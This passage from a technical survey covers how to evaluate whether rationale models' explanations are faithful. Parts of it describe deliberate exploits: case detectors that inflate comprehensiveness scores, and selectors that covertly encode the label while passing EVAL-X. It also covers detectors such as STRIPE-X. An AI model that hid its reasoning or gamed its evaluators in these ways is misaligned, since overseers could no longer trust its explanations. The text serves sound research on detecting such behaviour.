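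Hooker and colleagues' fix, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the features ranked most important from both the training and test data, then trains a new network from scratch. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted features probably contained useful information. In a test with artificial data, only 4 of 16 features were informative, and Hooker and colleagues ranked these last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted 75% of the features and began deleting the informative ones.

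Retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a repeated clue is gone. ROAR evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the rationale for one beer review is faithful. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of deleted pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps.

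For a rationale model, the retrained network would learn to predict labels from complements. This can show how much evidence the selector left behind, but not whether the original classifier relied on the rationale. The network might also learn to predict the label from the positions of the deleted words. For models that select their own inputs, Hooker and colleagues also say to mask the unused features before retraining. The classifier in a rationale model uses none of the complement, so masking the complement and then deleting the rationale leaves nothing to train on.

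Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, want to keep the model that needs explaining. They point out that when a particular trained model's confidence falls, the cause is clear, because only the input changed. They instead object that unfamiliar inputs make importance scores depend on accidents such as the network's random starting weights, when people expect the scores to reflect what the network learned from data. For example, suppose a network has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and we score a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol that wasn't in the training data. The network's output for the symbol, and therefore the word's score, depends on those accidents.

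They therefore add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Compared with standard training, this raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary test sets by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

Training on masked texts also changed the scores a great deal. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. On yes-or-no questions about passages, the best sets had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for standard networks but only 0.32 for networks trained on masked texts. They think the gap arises because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme. A standard network's good score may therefore come partly from its odd reactions to text with words removed.

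This repair has to happen before or during training, so it can't correct the scores of a model already in use. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the starting weights. A real complement still differs from a random selection because it lacks the most informative words. In a rationale model, the classifier would have to train on random selections as well as the selector's choices. This would make it a somewhat different classifier, though probably a better one, since random selections also make codes harder to learn.

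How researchers delete a word matters for standard networks. On sentences about films, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol from BERT's original training. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which blank out a random part of each word's vector. For sufficiency, less important words have more of their vectors blanked out. Most rationale models use a yes-or-no mask, which gives every word an importance of exactly 1 or 0. The soft scores then blank out whole words or nothing, so they are the same as the ordinary scores and don't help.

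### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues exploited the fact that altered texts look different from ordinary ones. They started with an ordinary BERT classifier and a method that marks the top 10% of words in each text as the explanation. They then trained a second BERT network, the *case detector*, to recognise which kind of input it has received. With two labels there are five kinds: the full text, the explanation for each label, and the words that remain after deleting each explanation. The training data is easy to make because a program can split each training text into the explanation and the remaining words.

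The detector then controls what the combined model does:

1. If the input is a full text, the original classifier answers as usual.
2. If the input is an explanation for "positive", the model gives "positive" a probability of 1.
3. If the input is what remains after deleting an explanation for "positive", the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.

The same rules apply to "negative". On ERASER's film reviews, the predictions for full texts were as accurate as before, with an F1 of 92.4, and the explanations were the same. In the table, higher is better for both scores:

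| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

With the detector, random words scored much higher on comprehensiveness than any real method did without it, even though the detector recognised the right case only 85.0% of the time for random words. For attention, it did so 93.3% of the time. On two other ERASER datasets, F1 on full texts fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some full texts for altered ones.

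Sufficiency rose less than comprehensiveness because it had little room to rise. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it read only the explanation. It was 77.7% confident when it read only the rest of the text, so comprehensiveness had a lot of room to rise.

Hsia and colleagues deny that their method is mere gaming, because a benchmark exists to make people optimise for it, and a useful one would reward only real improvements. This is a strong argument against using these scores to rank competing models. One could still argue that the scores mean something for honestly built models, since nobody puts a case detector into a model by accident.

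The exploit is a weaker argument against every other use of the score. It proves that a model's ordinary predictions and explanations don't determine its comprehensiveness, since two models that agree on both can score 0.01 and 0.65. It doesn't show how far apart two models would be if nobody had tried to raise the score. The evidence from Hase and colleagues is more relevant to that question. They changed only the training texts, without aiming at a higher score, and comprehensiveness still moved by up to 24 points out of 100.

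Comparing explanations of one fixed network is safer than comparing networks, because the same network reacts to the altered text in every case, although some explanations may trigger its odd reactions more than others. When LIME scores 0.187 and random words score 0.058 on the same classifier, that is some evidence that LIME found words the classifier responds to. Two rationale models always have different classifiers, so their scores may also differ because the classifiers react differently to altered text.

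Carton and colleagues show the same problem without any exploit. They scored the same human-marked words with different classifiers. In five of six datasets, the words had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa, their most accurate network, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled.

We could raise a rationale model's comprehensiveness score even more easily than Hsia and colleagues did. In normal use, the model's classifier never reads a complement, so we can train it to give any answer on complements. If we train it to answer 50/50 on them, its confidence without the rationale will fall, while its predictions from rationales need hardly change. Some methods, such as the self-training network, include a similar step for legitimate reasons.

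Another way to get high scores is to search directly for an explanation that scores well. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) take a trained classifier and adjust a mask for each text until the classifier is confident when given the selected words but not when given the rest. Such a search easily produces inputs on which networks behave unpredictably, so they add noise and favour longer passages. The search doesn't change the classifier, so it doesn't distort the model being explained. But a high score mainly confirms that the search worked, and isn't independent evidence that the selected words are the reason for the prediction on the full text.

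### What agreement with people can show

The words that people mark don't depend on how a network reacts to text with words deleted. ERASER offers two ways to compare these marked words with a rationale. One is the word-level F1 described earlier. The other divides the number of words that two passages share by the number of words in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. The six-word phrase about the beer's colour lies entirely inside the 22-word sentence that an annotator might mark, but this measure counts it as a miss because 6/22 is about 0.27.

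An F1 score should be compared with the score expected by chance. For appearance, annotators marked 18.5% of the words in the beer reviews. If a selector kept a random 10% of the words, its precision would be about 18.5%, its recall 10% and its F1 about 13. The original design, which trained without human marks, scored 48.8, so its selector must have found many of the passages that people consider relevant. A model whose rationales were all full stops would fail this test, so measuring agreement is useful for detecting degeneration. High agreement can also support the data reading if the annotators marked the real reasons for the rating.

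Agreement with human marks can't show that the model relied on the marked words. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews, attention weights agreed best with human marks, scoring 0.417 on a measure that rewards ranking the marked words highly. LIME scored 0.280, hardly better than the 0.259 of random rankings. But LIME scored better than attention on comprehensiveness, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

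DeYoung and colleagues tested the 2016 design on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When trained with human marks, it answered 47.7% of the questions correctly and its rationales had an F1 of 0.331. Without the marks, its training degenerated and the F1 was 0.000, but it still answered 47.6% correctly. The marks improved the selected words but barely changed the accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector, which makes its prediction before it picks any words, would probably agree with people rather well.

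Human marks are also an inconsistent standard, because annotators agree more on some tasks than on others. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three annotators reached only 0.46 on hate speech. Two reached 0.84 on single sentences from film reviews, but they were checking rationales that a language model had proposed, which may have raised their agreement.

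Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often do poorly on the deletion scores. With RoBERTa, the rationales' comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across six datasets. Some rationales scored poorly because annotators left out relevant text. One marked the release date in a passage about an album but not the album's title, which the model needed to check the claim. Another marked one personal attack in a comment and missed the second. In other cases the model hadn't learned a connection that people see, for example that a man who sits on a couch isn't lying on it.

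A selector that copied people perfectly would get mediocre deletion scores, and people might think that one with excellent deletion scores had chosen the wrong words. Human marks in film reviews are also redundant. Carton and colleagues removed random words from them and found that the rest stayed sufficient until many words were gone. A model that keeps only one of several equally good phrases will therefore have low recall, even though it has kept everything it needed.

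A low deletion score for human rationales doesn't mean that the marked words are bad evidence. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, argue that sufficiency largely measures the effect of the surrounding words. In one of their examples, a network was more confident that a sentence was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence. On average, the surrounding words increased confidence for BERT but reduced it for ModernBERT, a newer network of similar size. The sufficiency of the human rationales did not predict whether training with them would improve classification.

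Recent papers still rank rationale models by agreement with people. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used F1 as their main measure to compare A2I with other remedies for degeneration. That suits their aim of explaining the data, but it would not support a claim about why the model made a prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* combines both kinds of test in an overall score, which adds word-level F1, passage-level F1 and comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency. A less faithful model can therefore score as well as a more faithful one if the words it selects agree better with people's choices.

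## Tests that detect encoding

A selector that encodes the label in its choice of words can still get good deletion scores and agree with human annotations. A test for encoding has to separate the information in the selected words from the information in the fact that the selector chose them.

### Hiding the words

The simplest test replaces every selected word with the same symbol and trains a new network to predict the label from the pattern of kept and dropped positions. Zheng and colleagues' one-or-two-word selector and the selector that picks one pixel per digit would both fail, because the network could predict the label from the positions alone.

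The check can miss codes that depend on which words the selector keeps. If a selector keeps one full stop for "positive" and one comma for "negative", the mask shows a single kept position in both cases. The network can then learn something about the label only if full stops and commas tend to appear in different positions. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector always keeps three words, so the number of kept words is unrelated to the label. In the three-bit example, the mask is equivalent to $c$, which on its own is unrelated to the label.

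Jacovi and Goldberg got scores above chance for trained rationale models. Such scores don't prove that the selector uses a code, because masks can also differ between the classes without one.

### EVAL-X: an evaluator that never learned the code

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, the test behind the 11.4% accuracy on L2X's single pixels. It works as follows:

1. For each training text, a program draws a random mask that keeps every word with probability 0.5, whatever the text contains.
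2. A new network, the *evaluator*, learns to predict the label from the kept words, with a mask symbol in place of each dropped word.
3. The selector under test then processes new texts, and the evaluator predicts their labels from its rationales.
4. The evaluator's accuracy is compared with that of the rationale model's own classifier.

In symbols, the evaluator $q$ learns by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid r \odot x)\big],$$

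where $r$ is the random mask. Because $r$ has no connection to the text, the evaluator can't learn that a certain position stands for a certain label. A perfect evaluator would give the true probability of the label for any set of words at any positions.

The random masks can cause a problem for text. In a 145-word review, they almost always keep between 55 and 90 words, whereas a rationale with 10% of the words has 14 or 15. Such a rationale is out of distribution for the evaluator, so it may score low only because the evaluator performs poorly on so few words. One remedy is to draw masks at several rates, as Hase and colleagues did for ordinary classifiers. Puli and colleagues instead take masks that the selector produces and apply them to randomly chosen texts. These masks have realistic lengths and positions but are unrelated to the label of the text they are applied to.

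### REAL-X: training the selector against an evaluator

REAL-X uses a network of this kind as its classifier and trains the selector against it. Jethani and colleagues found little difference between training the two networks at the same time and training the classifier first. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and gradient estimator but trains both networks jointly.

On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected 93.5% to 98.4% of the features that mattered, compared with 75.6% to 86.3% for the joint methods. It also selected more useless features than INVASE and BASE-X did. On the first dataset, 10.7% of its selected features were useless, against 1.3% for each of those methods.

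The same experiment shows that a missing control-flow feature can have little effect on EVAL-X. INVASE left that feature out more than half the time, yet accuracy was only 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points lower with EVAL-X than with INVASE's own classifier. For REAL-X, which never left it out, the difference was 0.3 to 1.5 points.

On images of digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 7 points lower with the evaluator than with its own classifier. The evaluator and the classifier both learn from random selections, so a code between selector and classifier can't easily explain this gap. More likely, the selector adapts to quirks of its classifier that the evaluator only partly shares.

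Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A network that saw the whole image classified 78.0% correctly. L2X reached 75.0% with its own classifier but only 54.0% with the evaluator, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, close to guessing. REAL-X had higher accuracy with the evaluator than the joint methods did.

Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether each selection provided enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). These rankings are strong evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, and the evaluator's results support the view that the other methods had encoded the diagnosis.

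### Two ways to pass EVAL-X while encoding the label

Hsia and colleagues deliberately built selectors that encode the label and pass EVAL-X. They counted encoding as detected if the evaluator's score was more than 10% below the model's own, a cutoff they chose themselves.

Their first method is the selector that predicts a film review's label and keeps the words most typical of that label. It ranks words by likelihood ratio, which is a word's frequency under that label divided by its frequency under the other. With ten words, the evaluator scored 83.7%, just close enough to the original classifier's 92.5% for the method to pass the test. Results varied by about 5 points between five evaluators that differed only in their random seed, so the method may well have failed with some of them.

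EVAL-X did detect shorter versions, with accuracies of 61.5% for one word and 77.6% for five. But accuracy rose to 89.4% with 20 words and to 92.4% with 100, the latter practically the same as the original classifier's. Twenty words are under 3% of an average review in this dataset.

The evaluator correctly treats the words of praise in these rationales as evidence of a positive review, and a selector that did no encoding might have kept some of them too. But the evaluator receives only the rationale, so its output can't show whether the selector left out just as many words of criticism.

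In the second method, the selector predicts the label, runs the evaluator on each word of the review separately, and keeps one word for which the evaluator outputs that label. Anyone with the evaluator's weights can use this method to make the evaluator's accuracy equal the model's with one word per review.

Someone without the evaluator's weights can train substitute networks, because the training procedure and data are known. Hsia and colleagues trained four networks with different random seeds and chose words by majority vote. The real evaluator's accuracy was 80.0% with 10 words, 83.0% with 50 and 91.0% with 100. They count the method as undetected from 50 words on. However, 83.0% is 9.5 percentage points below 92.5%, just within the 10-point cutoff, so a slightly stricter cutoff would change the result at 50 words.

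No single cutoff works well for both kinds of case. A 10-point cutoff would miss both the likelihood-ratio selector and INVASE's omission of the control-flow feature. A 2-point cutoff would catch INVASE on two of the three datasets but would also flag REAL-X on the digits.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for scores of this kind. A score *weakly detects* encoding if no selector that encodes can get the best possible score. It *strongly detects* encoding if every selector that doesn't encode scores higher than every selector that does.

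One version of EVAL-X scores a selector by the average log probability that a perfect evaluator gives to the correct label. This version is provably a weak detector, because a selector can reach the best possible score only if its rationales allow the same predictions as the full texts. In that case, the choice of words gives no further information about the label.

A limit on length can put that best score out of reach. In the three-bit example, the encoding selector shows only the bit that applies. A perfect evaluator expects the label to equal that bit with probability 0.7, but it does so 90% of the time, so the score is $0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 = -0.44$ nats. The same calculation for other selectors gives:

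| What the selector shows | Encodes? | Log score (higher is better) | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit that applies | No | −0.33 | 90% |
| Only the bit that applies | Yes | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | 50% |

When the selector can show only one bit, the encoder gets the best EVAL-X score. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector, and this problem is most likely to affect people who want short rationales.

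Accuracy is even less reliable than the log score. The encoder reaches 90%, the same as the selector that also shows $c$, so on accuracy EVAL-X isn't even a weak detector. Puli and colleagues found such ties in simulations for both accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well the evaluator ranks positive cases above negative ones. Hsia and colleagues used these two measures in their attacks.

Two other scores in the comparison, which Puli and colleagues call ROAR and FRESH, fail to detect encoding even weakly. Both test how well a network can predict the label from the inputs the selector did not choose. In the three-bit example, the encoder removes the only bit that matters, and the remaining two carry no information about the label. Both scores therefore give this encoder the best possible result.

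The name FRESH is misleading here. In Jain and colleagues' training method of the same name, the final classifier never reads the remaining words, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Measuring that classifier's accuracy would still be no better a way to detect encoding, because a classifier trained on the three-bit encoder's selections would reach the best possible log score of −0.33.

### ENCODE-METER and STRIPE-X

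Puli and colleagues therefore measure the encoding itself. ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between the label $y$ and the indicator $E_v$ of whether the selector chose exactly the positions $v$, given the words $a$ at those positions:

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

It is zero exactly when the selector $e$ doesn't encode.

To estimate it, they reverse the question. Instead of asking how much the selection reveals about the label, they ask how much the label reveals about the selection, which gives the same amount of mutual information. The procedure needs two networks:

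1. An evaluator, trained as in EVAL-X, predicts the label from the words at the given positions.
2. A second network sees the same words and predicts whether the selector chose exactly those positions. It makes this prediction once without the label and once with it.
3. The program draws labels from the evaluator's predictions and measures how far each one shifts the second network's answer. The average shift is the estimate.

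Suppose the networks receive $a = 1$ in the three-bit example. Without the label, the probability that the selector showed $a$ is 0.5. It rises to 0.64 if the label is 1 and falls to 0.17 if the label is 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of such shifts, is 0.04 nats for label 1 and 0.24 nats for label 0. The average, weighted by the labels' probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.10 nats, which matches the direct calculation for this example.

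STRIPE-X subtracts this quantity from the EVAL-X log score, multiplied by a penalty weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\,\phi(e).$$

All their experiments set $\alpha$ to 20. This lowers the three-bit encoder's score from −0.44 to about −2.5, far below that of the selector that always shows $c$, which has no penalty and stays at −0.69.

The value −0.69 is also a useful threshold. With two equally common labels, it is the score of an evaluator that always gives each label a probability of 50%. If the estimates are right, a selector that doesn't encode can't score lower, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 is evidence of encoding, even without another selector for comparison.

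A score above the threshold is much less informative. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any encoding selector and any selector that doesn't encode, some $\alpha$ is large enough to rank them correctly. But the required $\alpha$ grows without limit as the encoding gets weaker, so any fixed $\alpha$ will miss some selectors that encode weakly. At $\alpha = 20$, for example, a selector with 0.001 nats of encoding loses only 0.02.

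Strong detection is also a debatable goal for text. A strong detector would have to rank a selector that always keeps the first word of a review above one that works from a published list of praise and criticism, because only the list-based selector encodes under the strict definition. For many purposes, it would be better to report the EVAL-X score and ENCODE-METER separately and let the reader weigh them.

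### Cats, dogs and a language model

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images with a colour and two animal pictures, where the colour decides which picture determines the label. They compared two selectors that don't encode with three that do. For ROAR, as for the other two scores, higher is better:

| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the picture that applies | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
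| Always the bottom picture | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, as a code for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best fits the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the picture that applies | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

STRIPE-X is the only score that ranks both non-encoding selectors above all three encoding ones. It also flagged REAL-X as encoding when REAL-X could select only one patch.

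The result for the last row was closer than it looks, since with $\alpha = 10$ instead of 20, the selector would have scored −0.64 and stayed above the threshold. The gap between that row's two log scores implies an ENCODE-METER estimate of about 0.02 nats. If each picture clearly shows a cat or a dog and both are equally common, the true value should be about 0.22. For the code in the colour patches, the implied estimate is 0.26, but the true value should be 0.69.

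Both errors are in the direction we would expect from imperfect training. If the second network fails to learn how the label relates to the selection, its output doesn't change when it is given the label, and the estimate is close to zero. A low ENCODE-METER score may therefore reflect a poorly trained network rather than a selector that doesn't encode.

A flawed evaluator can also make EVAL-X scores misleading. Puli and colleagues give an example with two inputs of pure noise, where the evaluator outputs 1 when it is given only the first and 0 when it is given only the second. A selector that has access to the label can pick whichever input produces the right answer and get a perfect EVAL-X score. The majority-vote attack on film reviews exploits real evaluators in much the same way.

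The team then applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3's explanations of film reviews in which a closing sentence may reverse the meaning of two adjectives. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, well above −0.69, so it did not indicate encoding on its own. The ENCODE-METER estimate was 0.114, which brought the STRIPE-X score down to $-0.497 - 20 \times 0.114 = -2.78$. This score didn't show how the explanations encoded the prediction, and the researchers learned only from individual reviews that the explanations left out the closing sentence.

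This experiment used 8,136 of 10,000 reviews, those with the five most common selections. The reviews all followed a fixed template, so the selector often chose the same positions. In ordinary beer reviews, almost every mask would be unique, and the second network would have hardly any examples of a selector choosing the same positions twice. A second version of the estimator has a generative model write new texts around the selected words and reruns the selector on them. This avoids training a new network for each selector, but a 20-word mask would still very rarely repeat exactly. Using STRIPE-X on ordinary reviews would probably require grouping similar masks or restricting the selector to a few sentences.

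### Predicting a verdict without the claim

*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measures encoding more simply. Its *degree of unfaithfulness* is the rationale model's accuracy minus the accuracy of an independent network on the same rationales. This resembles EVAL-X, except that the independent network is trained on full texts. Because its training included few fragments, part of any gap may come from unfamiliar input.

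The main experiment doesn't depend on that network. In FEVER, you usually can't tell whether a document supports a claim without reading the claim, and a BERT classifier that read only the documents was right 56% of the time. Holvoet trained rationale models with an added penalty for selecting words from the claim. The best models selected none of the claim but still classified 80% of the test cases correctly at a 10% selection rate and 78% at a 20% rate. The full-text network got only 49% right from the same rationales, which gives a degree of unfaithfulness of 0.33 on the validation data.

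Since the documents alone predict so little, the classifier must have got information about the claim from the selector's choices. One case suggests a mechanism. For the claim that Harris Jayaraj is Indian, the selector kept "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. If the selector tends to keep words that match the claim, their selection alone could indicate that the document supports it. The claim would then act as a control-flow feature. Other rationales were harder to interpret, such as one that mostly repeated "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia". Holvoet looked for a pattern in the selected words and found none.

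The penalty forced the model to avoid the claim, but some models trained without the penalty avoided the claim nearly as much. In 14 ordinary training runs with different selection rates and random seeds, the selector kept between 2% and 94% of the claim. Some models that kept only 2% to 4% still classified 75% to 77% of the test cases correctly. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary joint training can produce encoding in text, although it comes from a single model design.

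The evidence is weaker on MultiRC. Models that selected nothing from the question or the answer reached 60% and 64% accuracy, compared with 74% for a network given the full input. The degree of unfaithfulness was only 0.03 and 0.08, because the models' low accuracy limits how much they can outperform an independent network that is close to guessing.

Holvoet also trained models to reduce the gap by penalising the squared difference between the classifier's output and that of a fixed independent network on the same rationale. On FEVER, the average degree of unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 at a 10% selection rate and from 0.11 to 0.03 at 20%. But among the models with the best validation accuracy at 10%, the one trained with the new penalty had a degree of unfaithfulness of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the one trained without it.

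A smaller gap is partly to be expected, because the penalty rewards agreement with the same kind of network that the measure uses. The selectors also now kept at least 60% of the claim in every run, which is stronger evidence because the penalty didn't directly require it. But the penalty doesn't prevent one kind of encoding, in which the selector first works out the label and then chooses words from which the independent network will predict it, as in the second attack on EVAL-X.

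## Planted evidence, user studies and a complete evaluation

Holvoet could detect encoding on FEVER because the right verdict depends on the claim. With ordinary reviews, nobody knows in advance which words a network will use. Researchers can address this by altering the data so that only certain words can determine the label, then training a model on the altered texts and checking which words it selects.

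### Articles that decide the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with 12,000 beer reviews, keeping 1,000 of them for testing:

1. A program discards the ratings and labels each review positive or negative by coin flip.
2. In positive reviews, it changes every "a", "an" and "the" to "the". In negative reviews, it changes them all to "a".
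3. A rationale model trains on the altered reviews.

After the coin flips, "delicious" is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and only the articles predict the label. A model that ignored the articles would get about 50% right and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 55% on 1,000 test reviews. The trained models all exceeded 97%, so they must have used the articles.

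The coin flips matter because a network can ignore a planted cue if the natural evidence is good enough. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the animal, and the designers assumed the network used the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures did well when given the animal alone, the background alone, or both. Altering both classes also matters, because if only positive reviews contained a planted word, a model could predict "negative" from its absence, and no selected word could show that.

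Zhou and colleagues tested the coin-flip design from 2016 and the HardKuma model. They trained both to select a target share of the words and dropped the penalty on breaks in the selection, since articles are scattered through a text. Articles make up 7.9% of the words. At a selection rate of 7%, a perfect selector would keep only articles. At 15%, it would keep all of them, and its precision would be 7.9/15, or 53%.

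Across five rates from 7% to 15%, both models came close to the best possible precision and recall, except for the HardKuma model at 7%, which tended to keep the first few words of each review, some of which were articles. An attention-based network did far worse on the same task, giving articles 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their share of the words.

A harder version adds decoys. The program splits each review at the midpoint. In one half, the articles follow the label as before. In the other, they all become "a" or all become "the" at random, independently of the label. The models again exceeded 97% accuracy, and their rationales consisted almost entirely of articles. But both models kept some decoys and left out articles that indicated the label, especially the coin-flip design. A user would conclude that the decoys had influenced the prediction, although the classifier had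 learned to ignore them.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the noisy sampled gradient is the cause, though the objective may also contribute. Once a rationale contains one informative article, the classifier can predict the label, so choosing another informative article over a decoy barely improves the objective.

### From altered reviews to natural ones

A good result on altered data is weak evidence about natural data. In the altered data, any single informative article reveals the label, so a selector gains nothing by encoding its own prediction in the words it selects, and Zhou and colleagues report that they did not identify any Trojan explanations. In a natural review, the evidence is spread over several phrases and may conflict, so such encoding could help more. The tested model also differs from the one someone wants to use, because it learned from different labels.

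A bad result is more informative. If a selector picks decoys when one word determines the answer, there is little reason to trust it on harder texts, although the unusual data may have caused some of the errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before analysing their real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use known features and check that their explanation method finds them.

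Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, stay closer to natural data. They leave the original texts and labels mostly as they are and add 20% more examples, each a copy of a real text with invented symbols inserted and a label that depends only on the symbols. The network then has to learn the real task as well as the planted rule. Two checks confirm that it uses the rule:

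- On a test set where every text contains the symbols, the network should be right almost every time. The lowest accuracy in any of their experiments was 99.7%.
- A network trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on that test set. All of theirs got 50%.

Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. The experiments tested post-hoc methods, not rationale models, and some popular versions of those methods missed even simple rules.

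One of their rules would suit rationale models particularly well. The symbols "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third symbol appears in the same text. The third symbol is a control-flow feature, like the troponin test, and joint training may lead a selector to leave it out. If the model predicts the planted labels correctly but its rationales rarely include the third symbol, the selector's choice of words probably encodes whether that symbol is present.

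Real cues are seldom perfect, so it also makes sense to vary the strength of planted ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this with pictures of clothing in ten classes. A coloured patch, a background or a tint matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, where 10% would be chance. One test set keeps the same match between cue and class as in training, and another assigns the cue at random. A model that relies on the cue should do worse on the random set, which gives a measure of reliance that doesn't depend on any explanation. But when cues are imperfect, there is no longer a single right answer about what the model should select.

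### Predicting what the model will do

Planted evidence tests the model without users, while a simulation study tests whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of such a study with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In *forward simulation*, participants study 16 texts with the model's predictions and then predict its output on new texts. They then study the same 16 texts with explanations added and predict again. In *counterfactual simulation*, participants see a text, the model's prediction and an altered version of the text, and they predict the model's output for the altered version. They do this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it.

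Four precautions keep the result from being trivial:

- The explained texts are not the ones participants predict. Otherwise "funny tender beautiful" would give away the answer.
- Participants first make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, so any improvement comes from the explanations and not from the examples.
- The model is wrong on half of the texts. Otherwise people could do well by judging the sentiment themselves.
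- Participants have to answer every question, so a method can't look good by applying to only a few easy cases.

On sentences from film reviews, participants were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. Five explanation methods changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points. The results don't show that any method helped with text, though the margins are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. On tables of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8. This was one of two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

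None of the five methods was a rationale model, but the counterfactual version would be a good test of one. In the beer review from the start, the rationale is the phrase about the pleasant colour. A study could ask participants what happens to the prediction if "delicious" becomes "undrinkable". Someone who believes that the rationale is the reason for the prediction will say that nothing changes, but the prediction drops from five stars to two. People who never saw the rationale might well guess better. A simulation study can therefore give a misleading rationale a negative score, while a rating of how sensible the rationale looks would not.

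Studies with people are slow and small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, replace the participants with language models and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. For 18 language models that explained their own answers, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 over 7,000 pairs of questions. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them, so an average gain can coexist with some badly misleading cases.

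Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with those written by other models that had given the same answer. Rationale models need a similar control. If words picked by an unrelated model help people just as much, people have learned something about the review from the rationale, but little about the model being explained.

The altered inputs also need to be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues warn against changing only one feature at a time, which misses interactions, and against random insertions, which produce unrealistic inputs. They instead use real cases from the same dataset that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Beer reviews have no such closely matched cases, so someone would have to rewrite them, which brings back the problem of unnatural text.

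### How many words a reader needs

Rationale models usually aim for short selections on the assumption that people find them easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested this with a model that can be set to select any share of the words. For 100 film reviews, they showed 110 online workers either the model's rationales or random words of the same total length. They replaced the other words with strings of dots of random length to hide the review's length. The workers then guessed the sentiment of the full review.

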